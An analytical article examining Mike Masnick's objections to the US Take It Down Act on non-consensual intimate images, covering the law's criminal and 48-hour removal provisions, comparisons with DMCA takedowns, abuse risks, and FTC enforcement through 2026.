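# Mike Masnick's criticism of the Take It Down Act and of laws on AI-made intimate images

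## What the Take It Down Act requires and how removal by notice works

The Take It Down Act is a 2025 US federal law against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, published without that person's consent. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires websites and apps to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Mike Masnick has objected to the removal system since December 2024, when the Act was still a bill.

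Masnick founded and edits Techdirt, a blog on technology policy. Columbia World Projects' university biography, *Mike Masnick*, credits him with coining the term "Streisand effect" for when an attempt to suppress something online draws attention to it. He criticized takedown laws before the Act. Techdirt's *Our Comment On DMCA Takedowns*, a filing to the US Copyright Office, attacked the copyright removal system as censorship based on mere allegation, and his post *Take It Down Act Has Best Of Intentions, Worst Of Mechanisms*, also on Techdirt, made the same complaint about the new bill. Since August 2024 he has also sat on the board of Bluesky, a social network of the kind the Act regulates.

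### The harm behind the law

On October 2, 2023, Elliston Berry, then 14, woke in Aledo, Texas, to frantic texts from a friend. A schoolmate had taken innocent photos of Berry and two friends from social media and used AI to make the girls look nude. Within a day, fake nudes of nine girls were going around the school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The schoolmate had opened Snapchat accounts, asked other students to connect, and sent the pictures to those who accepted.

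The school identified the student within a week, but getting the pictures off Snapchat took eight and a half months, Berry testified at a field hearing in Dallas. The Senate Commerce Committee published highlights of the hearing in *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*. Her mother, Anna McAdams, said that Snapchat did not answer her requests or a warrant from the sheriff's department until Senator Ted Cruz's office reached the company. Francesca Mani, a student from Westfield, New Jersey, described a similar attack on her and other girls that same October.

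Real photographs had caused the same trouble for years. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, testified at the hearing about a Navy captain who built a fake Facebook profile of a former partner, used it to befriend her friends and coworkers, and showed them her intimate photos. Turkheimer said Facebook received 400 requests to remove the pictures and refused because it mistook the fake profile for the real one. Cruz sponsored the bill and ran the hearing, and the witnesses the committee quoted all wanted the bill passed. But Masnick also accepts that the harm is real, and he wrote in his post that the bill was "trying to do something good".

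Existing law helped only in part. Many states had outlawed sharing real intimate images without consent, but many of those laws did not cover AI fakes. A 2022 federal law let victims sue the person who shared an image, but whether it covers fakes is still unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Copyright offered a way to get a picture removed, but mostly to people who had taken it themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that someone who only appears in a photo most likely cannot send a copyright notice about it.

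### The crime

The statute, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), has two halves that operate independently. The criminal half targets the person who publishes the image. Where the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it through an online service, and must then prove four more things:

- For a real image, the defendant obtained or created it in circumstances where they knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy. For a digital forgery, the person did not consent to publication.
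- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended harm, or the publication caused it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

A "digital forgery" is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one when viewing it as a whole. An obvious cartoon would not qualify. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

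If the image shows someone under 18, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They don't have to prove anything about privacy, consent or public concern.

The same exceptions apply to real images and forgeries. They cover lawful police and intelligence work, people who publish images of themselves, and disclosures reasonably intended to help the person pictured. They also cover reasonable, good-faith disclosures made to the police, in court filings, for medical, scientific or educational purposes, to report unlawful content, or to seek help after receiving an unsolicited image. Images that already count as child pornography under federal law remain subject to that law and its penalties.

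Threatening to publish is a separate offense if the purpose is intimidation, coercion, extortion or mental distress. The maximum prison terms are:

| Offense | Adult pictured | Minor pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

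Courts can impose a fine, a prison sentence, or both. For the publishing offenses, they must also order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of any proceeds.

The Take It Down Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service noted that a court could decide that sending an image to one other person by direct message is not publishing. However, at least one federal court, interpreting a different part of the same communications statute, had treated Twitter direct messages as publishing. This uncertainty could matter in the kind of case that prompted the bill, since the Aledo student sent the fakes to accepted Snapchat contacts.

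### The removal duty

The other half of the Act applies to platforms and does not require a prosecution or court order. A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and either primarily provides a forum for material posted by users or deals in NCII as a regular part of its business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces this half, lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms as examples in its guidance for businesses. The definition has no minimum size. Congress also extended the FTC's authority under the Act to nonprofits, which are usually outside its authority.

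Broadband and email providers are exempt. Sites made up mainly of content that the operator selects are also exempt, if any chat or comment function is incidental to that content. A news site with comments under its articles would be an example. A site that deals in NCII cannot use this last exemption.

Every covered platform must post a conspicuous, plain-language explanation of how to ask for removal. The person pictured, or someone with authority to act for them, then sends a written request. To be valid, it must contain:

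- a physical or electronic signature;
- an identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it;
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform establish this;
- contact details.

Once a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. The FTC tells platforms that victims do not have to report each duplicate. It also recommends steps that the statute does not spell out, such as giving every request a tracking number and accepting reports from people who have no account.

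The Act protects a platform from liability for removing an image, even if the image later turns out to have been lawful. The platform must have acted in good faith, based on circumstances that made unlawful publication apparent.

The Act treats a platform's failure to "reasonably comply" as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The civil penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The Act gives victims no right to sue a slow platform, but they can complain to the FTC. The agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs them to a dedicated complaint site once 48 hours have passed without removal or a response.

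Whether the Act's removal duty covers digital forgeries remains an open legal question. The criminal provisions name "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service observed that a court could therefore read the removal duty as covering only real images. It also said the duty could be read to include forgeries, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC applies the duty to both real images and forgeries.

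Section 230, a provision passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Congress wrote the sex-trafficking laws known as FOSTA and SESTA as an exception to that shield. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that Congress took a different route with this Act, making noncompliance an unfair or deceptive practice. The Act does not address how it interacts with Section 230, so a platform facing an FTC case might still invoke Section 230 as a defense, and the FTC might answer that the newer law overrides it.

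### Hash matching and the voluntary tools

Large platforms usually find identical copies by hash matching. A program computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from an image file. Identical files always give the same hash, and nobody can rebuild the picture from it. A platform can therefore keep the hash of an image it has removed and compare it with the hash of each new upload.

Whether a hash can still identify an altered image depends on the algorithm. MD5, a general-purpose algorithm, produces a completely different hash if a single bit of the file changes. PhotoDNA and PDQ hash the visual pattern, so they can match an image after small changes such as resizing, but cropping it or applying a filter can still prevent a match.

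Two free services used this technique before the Act existed. StopNCII.org, for adults, opened in December 2021. According to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org*, the British charity's Revenge Porn Helpline runs the service and developed it with Meta. A person selects an image on their own device, which computes the hash, and only the hash goes to the participating companies. When an upload matches, the company checks the picture against its own rules and decides whether to block it. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported more than 785,000 cases and listed 17 partner services, including Facebook, TikTok, Snap, X, OnlyFans and Bluesky. The two million in the title refers to images the service is helping to protect, not images removed.

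The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organization, runs the equivalent service for pictures taken before the person turned 18. NCMEC launched it at the end of December 2022 with initial funding from Meta. The service is also called Take It Down, but it is separate from the statute, as the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* points out.

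Both services depend on companies choosing to take part, and neither works on encrypted messages. Both also need the image itself. NCMEC requires users to already have it on their device and warns them not to download it just to submit it. This makes the service hard to use for someone whose classmate made the fake and kept the file. A removal request under the Act needs only enough information for the platform to find the image.

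### The copyright model

The American precedent for removal by notice is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Its Section 512 offers online services a bargain. A service that cooperates in removing infringing material gets a "safe harbor", meaning that copyright owners cannot collect damages from it for what its users posted. The U.S. Copyright Office describes the sequence this way:

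1. **Notice.** The copyright owner or an agent writes to the service, identifying the work and the material that infringes it. The notice includes a signature, contact details, a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and a statement that the information is accurate. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner.
2. **Removal.** The service must act "expeditiously". The law sets no number of hours, and the Copyright Office expects larger services to move faster than small ones.
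3. **Word to the user.** The service promptly tells the person who posted the material that it is gone.
4. **Counter-notice.** That person can reply, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. They must give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. **Restoration.** The service puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the original notice reports having filed a lawsuit.

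Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice may have to pay the user's and the service's damages, costs and attorneys' fees. The same liability applies to knowing material misrepresentations in a counter-notice.

The Take It Down Act follows this sequence only as far as removal. It does not require platforms to notify the person who posted the image, and it has no counter-notice process, no timetable for restoration and no penalty of its own for knowingly false requests. A platform that ignores a valid request violates the Act. Compliance with a DMCA notice, by contrast, is legally voluntary, and a service that ignores one only gives up its safe harbor against a possible copyright suit.

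### The constitutional test and the dates

The Act's criminal provisions and its removal duty both restrict images because of what they show, so a court could apply strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction on speech only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states had upheld their laws against NCII by May 2025, most of them under strict scrutiny. Those rulings are relevant to the Act's criminal provisions, but the Act differs from the state laws mainly in its removal duty.

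The Senate passed the bill unanimously on February 13, 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28, according to Public Knowledge, a technology-policy group. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had endorsed the bill. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, and the criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which took effect on May 19, 2026.

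## The first objections, December 2024: false reports, 48 hours and small sites

In December 2024 the Take It Down bill went into a spending package that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. In a Techdirt post, Masnick attacked both the procedure and the bill, and urged Congress to slow down and write something narrower. The package collapsed after Elon Musk campaigned against it, and the sponsors had to start again in the new Congress. The law President Trump signed in May 2025 contains, word for word, the removal paragraph Masnick quoted in December, so Masnick's objections apply to it too.

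### False reports

Masnick starts with the general claim that any system that lets people remove content under legal threat "will inevitably be abused". That's probably true, but it's also true of most complaint systems worth having. The strength of his objection depends largely on how common the abuse is and what the law does to limit it.

Masnick wrote that "nothing in the law contemplates false notices". This is nearly right. The Act requires the sender to sign the request and state a good-faith belief, but it has no penalty for lying and no counter-notice process. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), which Techdirt republished, the law professors Jess Miers and Eric Goldman add that impersonating the person pictured also has no consequence under the Act.

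Still, the law leaves platforms more room to refuse than Masnick's post suggests. The duty covers only intimate images published without consent. Congress also asked people requesting removal to include any relevant information that would help the platform determine the lack of consent, which would be pointless if platforms had to accept every request. The FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply". The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, which the agency's chairman sent to large platforms shortly before the duty took effect, asks them to let people know that they removed the reported content, "or if not, why", so the agency expects some refusals. Masnick has a stronger case on whether platforms have an incentive to refuse.

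### The copyright record

Masnick's evidence for abuse comes from the DMCA. He quotes at length from an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, which gives examples of complainants using copyright notices to take down negative video game reviews, silence parody and shut down the YouTube accounts of civil society groups. He also cites "a huge 2016 study", which he says found abuse so frequent that it called the whole procedure into question.

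Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) published that study in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They drew on copyright notices that online services gave to Lumen, a research archive, between May and October 2013. With a team of graduate legal researchers, they read two random samples of removal requests by hand and compared the work each sender claimed with the material the sender wanted removed.

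| | All requests in the archive | Google Image Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 108 million | about 33,000 |
| Requests read | 1,826 | 1,732 |
| Typical sender | Automated systems working for large companies | Individuals and small businesses |
| Requests of questionable validity | 28.4% | 70.2% (36.8% without one prolific sender) |

In the general sample, 4.2% of requests plainly targeted the wrong material. One request on behalf of HBO, for the series "Girls", targeted an episode of "New Girl". There were doubts about whether 15.4% of requests met the DMCA's formal requirements, mostly because they did not properly identify the copyrighted work or the allegedly infringing material. Possible fair use, the copyright exception that protects uses such as parody and teaching, was the target of 7.3%. A request could fall into more than one of these groups.

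"Questionable" is a much weaker word than "abusive", though. Urban and colleagues wrote that they could not call these requests invalid without further investigation, and a sender whose program confuses two television shows is careless, not malicious. But they also gave senders the benefit of the doubt whenever the targeted material had disappeared, so they probably undercounted the errors.

Urban and colleagues warned readers against extending the results to all takedown notices, because Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests in the pool. A critical blog post, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, faulted press coverage for generalizing the figures in this way. Google and the Sloan Foundation helped fund the work, but the researchers reported that neither funder directed it or reviewed the results before release.

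The researchers' conclusions were milder than Masnick's paraphrase. They found that some of the system's most basic features worked well and that most services still had people reading the notices. They recommended repairs and did not question the whole procedure. The study doesn't support Masnick's argument as strongly as he suggests, because it documents a high rate of doubtful requests in one part of copyright enforcement and has no data on how often people would lie about intimate images.

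The Image Search sample, which Masnick doesn't mention, is closer to what the Act covers, because it involves pictures and mostly individual senders. One person, whom Urban and colleagues call by the pseudonym Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of those requests. She was in a dispute over modeling photographs of herself, and sent thousands of copyright requests, mostly against written posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. Copyright law covers none of those complaints. Her case fits Masnick's prediction that people will use a removal tool beyond its purpose to take down whatever they want gone, but it also fits the supporters' view that people with a real grievance turn to copyright when they have no better remedy.

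The Act's requests also won't necessarily be more accurate because people write them. Karaganis told the news site TorrentFreak, for its article *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that human senders were "even worse on average" than automated ones. He thought the problem with automation was that the volume of requests makes meaningful human review difficult or impossible.

The DMCA's own safeguards have a poor record. Services told Urban and colleagues that counter-notices were impractical and rare, and neither sample contained any. Goldman calls the DMCA's liability for bogus notices "a complete failure" and knows of no perjury prosecution over an exaggerated notice, though he thinks the threat may keep some senders honest. Masnick concedes that the DMCA's penalty is "rarely effective". He fairly treats this as a reason to expect worse from a law with no safeguards at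 all, but it also means that copying the DMCA's protections into the Act would not have fixed much.

### 48 hours, copies and small forums

Masnick also expected the law to force "basically every website" to buy image-matching software, which Meta and Google already have but a local book club forum can't afford. He thought sites would need it to meet the 48-hour deadline and to make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies".

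He is right that such a forum is covered, since the Act has no minimum size. The claim about software is more doubtful. "Known" could limit the duty to copies the operator has already noticed, which would require no scanning. But the Act also requires platforms to "identify" the copies, which suggests at least some searching. The FTC takes the broader view that platforms "must find and remove" duplicates, but presents hashing as something to "consider", mainly to stop removed images from coming back. In an analysis quoted on Techdirt, CDT acknowledged that the bill did not expressly mandate hash matching, but argued that regulators would probably treat it as a reasonable effort because large services already use it.

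That's plausible for a large service. It would be odd to expect the same of a volunteer with one server, although the Act doesn't say that reasonable efforts depend on size. Even a small site can find exact copies cheaply, because general-purpose hash functions are free and a forum with a few thousand pictures could run one overnight. Tools that catch resized or edited versions are expensive, but an edited version is arguably not an "identical" copy.

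The 2016 study's findings about smaller services support Masnick better here than its error rates do. Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and notice senders, and found that most services received few notices and reviewed them by hand. Many of these smaller services worried that the filtering and matching used by the largest platforms would become the required standard for everyone. The researchers recommended that such measures stay voluntary.

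The deadline may be a bigger burden than the software. The DMCA requires removal "expeditiously", which gives a small service some flexibility. The Act's 48-hour limit includes weekends and holidays, so a volunteer who goes away on Friday can be in violation by Sunday night.

The American Civil Liberties Union, the Internet Society and others complained in a letter quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* that the bill exempted email but not private messaging or storage services that use encryption. A service with end-to-end encryption can't see its users' pictures, so it can't check a report or search for copies. Miers fears that some providers will weaken their encryption to show they are making an effort.

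### Public concern and removal without a court

Masnick relies on CDT for his constitutional argument. Prosecutors must prove that an image of an adult is not a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no exception for images that are. CDT also objected that platforms would have to act before any court had decided whether the image was unlawful. It left open whether a narrower duty with proper safeguards could survive First Amendment scrutiny. By the time the bill passed the Senate, CDT and its cosigners were telling senators it was "likely unconstitutional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns as TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes*.

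The enacted text confirms both of CDT's factual points. The missing exception is the more serious problem, because it matters even when a removal request is truthful. Goldman describes an "Anthony Weiner problem", named after the congressman who at first denied sending sexual pictures of himself to women. If the women couldn't show the pictures, Weiner could have kept lying. Goldman raises this about the criminal provisions, where "public concern" at least offers a defense. Under the removal provisions, a politician like Weiner could truthfully state that he is the person in an explicit picture and did not agree to its publication. The platform would then have 48 hours to remove it.

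CDT's other complaint, that the duty doesn't expressly exempt commercial pornography, is less convincing. The duty doesn't apply where a performer agreed to publication, although a platform may struggle to confirm the agreement. A blanket exemption would leave performers without help when someone reposts their work against their wishes. Miers criticizes the criminal half because its "commercial setting" language may exclude sex workers from protection in the same way.

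Services also act on DMCA notices before a court has ruled, though they are free to refuse and risk being held liable in court.

Masnick ended by warning that the law could set a precedent, with Congress coming to expect that it can require the removal of any content it disapproves of. Becca Branum of CDT raised a similar worry on a Lawfare podcast, that the model could spread to material "even harder than NCII to identify". The worry has some basis in history, since people have long used notice and takedown for claims that have nothing to do with copyright, according to the law professor James Grimmelmann, whom The Regulatory Review quotes. But The Regulatory Review's example of the 48-hour rule spreading, an amendment to a British crime bill, shows it spreading to another country and not to another kind of speech.

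### One false report, under two laws

Suppose a volunteer runs a small neighborhood forum, and a member posts a photograph he took of a woman who chose to march topless at a protest. The photograph is lawful. The Act also doesn't require the forum to remove it, because its definition covers nudity in public only if the person did not expose herself voluntarily. A man who dislikes the protest wants the photograph removed.

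Under the DMCA, the man would have to pose as the copyright owner or the owner's agent, and declare under penalty of perjury that he has authority to act. The volunteer could refuse. The forum would lose its safe harbor for that picture, but it would risk only a copyright suit from somebody who doesn't own the copyright. If the volunteer removed the picture, she would have to tell the member promptly. The member could send a counter-notice with his name and address, and the picture would return after 10 to 14 business days unless the man sued. The member could also sue the man for knowingly misrepresenting his claim. The study's findings on counter-notices suggest he might not bother.

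Under the Take It Down Act, the man poses as the woman. He signs with her name, links to the picture, adds a sentence about consent and gives a new email address. The volunteer now has 48 hours to work through roughly the questions Goldman lists: whether the person in the picture is identifiable, whether that person sent the request, whether the picture counts as intimate, whether the person consented, and whether there are copies elsewhere on the forum. The volunteer can write back and ask, but if the request turns out to be valid, the 48 hours started when it arrived. If she removes the picture, she doesn't have to tell the member who posted it. The member can complain, and the volunteer can restore the picture, but at her own risk.

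eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), part of the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations, still listed a maximum penalty of $53,088 in July 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the volunteer thinks there is a 2% chance that the report is valid. The expected penalty for keeping the picture is 2% times the chance that the FTC acts on a valid report she ignored, times $53,088.

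| Choice | FTC always acts | FTC acts in 1 case in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the picture | about $1,060 | about $11 |
| Remove it in good faith | $0 | $0 |

Goldman notes that services already face no liability for removing users' content, so they don't need the Act's immunity clause. The clause applies only when the circumstances make it apparent that content was published unlawfully.

Removing the picture is always cheaper for the volunteer, but the size of the gap matters. If keeping it is worth $50 to her, because she likes the member or believes in the protest, she should keep it as long as the chance of enforcement is below about 5%. Ordinary stubbornness is enough to protect lawful speech when the gap is $11, but probably not when it is $1,060.

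The calculation leaves out that $53,088 is the maximum penalty and that a careful but mistaken refusal might still count as reasonable compliance. It also leaves out that an investigation takes time and incurs legal fees even if it ends without a penalty. A large platform can average the risk over thousands of reports, while a volunteer has to consider that a single report could ruin her. Branum told CyberScoop in May 2026 that the fines show "just how much incentive" platforms have to remove whatever people report.

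### Speed, proof and the proposed safeguards

The defenders' main reply is that victims need images removed quickly. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing to Pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act* calls removal on the basis of a good-faith request "essential to the goals of the legislation". Elliston Berry's case supports this, since she waited eight and a half months for Snapchat to act, and getting a court order for every image would take far too long. Masnick's post doesn't explain how a narrower law would have been fast enough for her.

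Another argument for the Act's light requirements is that demands for proof would deter victims. A 14-year-old may not have an identity document, and an adult may not want to send one to a site hosting her nude pictures. CDT accepted part of this, writing that a removal system "should minimize burden on victims".

Nudity is easier to recognize than copyright infringement. A moderator can see it at a glance, while fair use takes legal judgment, so a false report against a picture of a clothed politician should be easy to reject. But a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. The speech most at risk is therefore lawful nudity, including adult performers' work, art, protest photographs, and the LGBTQ+ material that Miers says platforms already remove too readily. That is a smaller category than Masnick's post implies, though the people whose speech falls into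 it have good reason to worry.

CDT wanted the bill to include exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern, and to require a statement under penalty of perjury from anyone filing on another person's behalf. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, suggested that Congress require an appeals process for people whose content a platform removes. Urban and colleagues had already recommended stronger safeguards for copyright takedowns, some of which would carry over. Senders would swear to the substance of their claims, their targets could win damages more easily, and a central archive would let researchers see how people use the system.

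Some of these safeguards would be riskier for victims than others. A full copy of the DMCA's counter-notice would be dangerous, since an abuser could get the picture back online within about two weeks unless the victim filed a lawsuit. A penalty for knowingly false requests would add one sentence to the form and hardly burden an honest victim. An appeal would also be fairly safe if the picture stayed down until the platform decided. Congress put none of these safeguards into the removal duty, but platforms can offer their own appeals.

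## From Trump's 2025 remark to FTC enforcement in 2026: who might misuse the Act

On March 4, 2025, less than three weeks after the Senate passed the Take It Down bill, President Trump praised it in an address to Congress. He introduced Elliston Berry, said he looked forward to signing the bill, and added, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind". He explained that nobody "gets treated worse than I do online", and members of Congress laughed.

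In Techdirt's *Trump Promises To Abuse Take It Down Act For Censorship*, published that week, Masnick called the remark "an explicit promise" to turn the law against protected speech. In December he had mostly worried about how people might misuse a removal form, but now he also worried about the government that would enforce the law.

He expected some readers to reply that NCII is harmful enough to justify losing some lawful speech. He answered that victims wouldn't get the protection meant to justify that loss. A law with big, exploitable flaws would mainly serve powerful people who want to silence critics, and that would discredit it. Courts might then strike it down entirely, leaving victims where they started.

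### What Trump could remove

Masnick infers a lot from one sentence. Trump didn't name a post, critic or platform, and he has the same right as anyone else to ask for the removal of a fake nude of himself. But he was complaining about how people treat him online, which for a president mostly means criticism and mockery. The remark is decent evidence that he sees the law as a tool against people who are rude about him, but weak evidence that he has a plan to use it that way.

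The Act's text would not help him much against ordinary criticism:

- An article, a written post or a clothed photograph falls outside the removal duty, however unflattering it is.
- So does an obvious nude cartoon.
- A lifelike AI nude made as political satire could fall within the duty, if the duty covers forgeries at all.
- A genuine explicit photograph that exposes a politician's lie could fall within it too, as in Goldman's Weiner example.

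The last two are real gaps, but a president who wanted to suppress news coverage would find them of little use.

A platform might still give in to a request that has no legal basis. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked what website would stand up to an elected official "with the power to start an investigation or prosecution". That power comes mostly from the official's office rather than from the Take It Down Act. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Masnick wrote that Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had got Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps she didn't like. She didn't need the Act for that. The episode supports Masnick's view of what the administration intends, but it also suggests that the Act adds less to the administration's power than he fears.

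### "Duty of care" and the threat of prison

Masnick wrote about the bill again on April 28, 2025, the day the House passed it, in Techdirt's *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act*. He wrote that Congress had combined vague "duty of care" requirements with harsh criminal penalties, and said that pairing them invited censorship.

The Take It Down Act contains no duty of care. That phrase is from a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent a list of harms to minors. The Take It Down Act's removal duty is much more specific.

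Masnick has a better case that the Act is vague. Congress didn't explain what "reasonable efforts" or "reasonably comply" mean. A month before the removal duty took effect, privacy lawyer Casey Waughn said companies still needed guidance on what counts as a good-faith effort, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026).

He also argued that the criminal penalties would make false claims more attractive, because people could threaten prison. This blurs the two halves of the Act. Riana Pfefferkorn, who has studied AI-generated child abuse imagery for several years, explains in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) that the criminal half applies to users, not platforms. Someone making a false claim could still frighten the person who posted the picture by threatening prosecution, but only a prosecutor could carry out the threat.

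### A victims' group that declined to support the bill

The best evidence in Masnick's April post is a long quotation from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), which campaigns for victims of NCII and has written a model federal law against it. CCRI supported the bill's criminal provision on real images, which closely resembles CCRI's model law and the state laws that have survived constitutional challenge. It also called speedy removal "laudable".

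CCRI objected to the removal provision as written. It considered the provision unconstitutionally vague and overbroad, because people and platforms would struggle to understand what it required and because it reached well beyond unlawful images. It also expected the lack of safeguards to encourage bad-faith reports. CCRI wrote that these flaws would be alarming under any government, but that the administration's "explicit commitment to selectively enforcing laws for political purposes" made them fatal. It said it could not support a bill that put at risk the people it exists to protect, including LGBTQIA+ people and people of color.

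After the bill passed, CCRI criticized the FTC's leadership more directly, complaining that the agency's chair had promised to punish platforms "on an ideological, as opposed to principled, basis" (quoted in TechCrunch, *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*, 2025).

This should worry the bill's supporters more than Trump's remark, because CCRI wants fast removal to work and has no obvious reason to protect platforms. But Masnick exaggerates when he opens his post by saying that the people the bill was meant to help opposed it. One victims' group declined to support the bill, though it liked part of it.

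CCRI's statement also weakens Masnick's prediction that courts may strike down the whole law. If the criminal provision on real images resembles laws that courts have upheld, a court could reject the removal duty and leave that provision in place. Losing the 48-hour rule would seriously hurt victims, but publishing real intimate images without consent would still be a crime.

### The case for passing it anyway

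Senator Cruz argued that the bill would give victims "the power to reclaim their privacy and dignity" by making large technology companies remove images without delay. His co-sponsor, Senator Amy Klobuchar, said that such images "can ruin lives and reputations", according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. More than 100 organizations supported the bill, including victims' advocates, police groups and technology companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Unanimously Passes*.

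Berry, whom Trump credited with helping the bill through the Senate, was the best-known victim behind it. The National Network to End Domestic Violence wrote in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that harassment continues while an image stays up, and that survivors may lose jobs, housing or their safety. Many have to ask several platforms to remove it, often without success. The network also valued having one federal process in place of uneven state laws.

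People outside Trump's circle of allies also supported the bill. The consumer group Public Citizen called it "crucial" in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published. Masnick was baffled to see Tim Wu and Zephyr Teachout, whom he described as self-proclaimed progressives, at a press conference in favor of it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had warned in committee that people could abuse the bill, but only two House members voted against it, Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison.

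Defenders also had a constitutional argument. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* points out that the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material, obscenity or speech integral to a crime. CDT accepted that some NCII falls into unprotected categories, but thought some was probably protected, though "unquestionably harmful".

The supporters' case depends on fair enforcement. Adi Robertson, an editor at The Verge, asked Cruz's and Klobuchar's offices how the FTC might enforce the law against X, Elon Musk's social network. Neither office responded before she published.

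### Two kinds of selective enforcement

The FTC decides which platforms to investigate, so it could target those the administration dislikes. Robertson, in *The Take It Down Act isn't a law, it's a weapon* (2025), gave Wikipedia as an example. The site depends on material from users, and Musk and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, had both attacked it. She imagined trolls flooding Wikipedia with deepfakes and the FTC responding with a punitive investigation. Wikipedia's nonprofit status would not protect it under the Act. Robertson also thought the administration could threaten Apple over its encrypted messages, then drop the matter if the company invested enough in American factories.

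The FTC could also do nothing about platforms the administration likes. Robertson doubted that it would step in if X ignored the Act completely. Musk was then running DOGE, a government office that was cutting other agencies, and X had already dismissed many of its moderators. She had similar doubts about Meta and TikTok.

Masnick's two posts are about the first danger, while Robertson gives more weight to the second, leniency. Leniency seems more likely because it doesn't require a legal theory or even a decision. Courts can throw out a bad FTC case, but they will rarely order the agency to enforce the Act. Victims can't sue under the Act themselves, so they can't make up for the agency's inaction.

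An honest agency could end up with a similar pattern because it has to choose its cases. Becca Branum of CDT said monitoring and enforcement on this scale would take staff and technology comparable to a major social network's, according to CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* (2026). She doubted the agency could enforce the law fairly but approved of its demand for clear and simple reporting forms.

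Masnick said little about the FTC in his own words in the 2025 posts, and the warning about a "partisan FTC" in his April post is a quotation from Branum. By June 2026 he was directly attacking Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, but over cases that did not involve the Act. In January the FTC had demanded internal documents from WPATH, a professional association for transgender health. A federal judge, James Boasberg, found that the demand had chilled the association's protected speech. A month later the FTC sued WPATH in a different court, in Texas. Masnick also cited a 2025 ruling against the agency in a case involving Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media.

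None of this concerned intimate images, but the FTC would use the same investigative powers against a platform. The WPATH case suggests that Ferguson's FTC will pursue an organization over speech it dislikes, and that losing in court may not stop it for long.

### Enforcement since April 2026

The public record of enforcement is short:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Justice Department | James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in the first conviction under the Act |
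| Mid-May | FTC | Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies about the coming deadline |
| May 19 | FTC | The removal duty took effect, and the agency opened its complaint site |
| May 20 | FTC | The agency warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools |
| By June | Justice Department and Homeland Security | The departments seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com |
| September 23 | FTC | The agency published advice on reporting platforms that don't respond |

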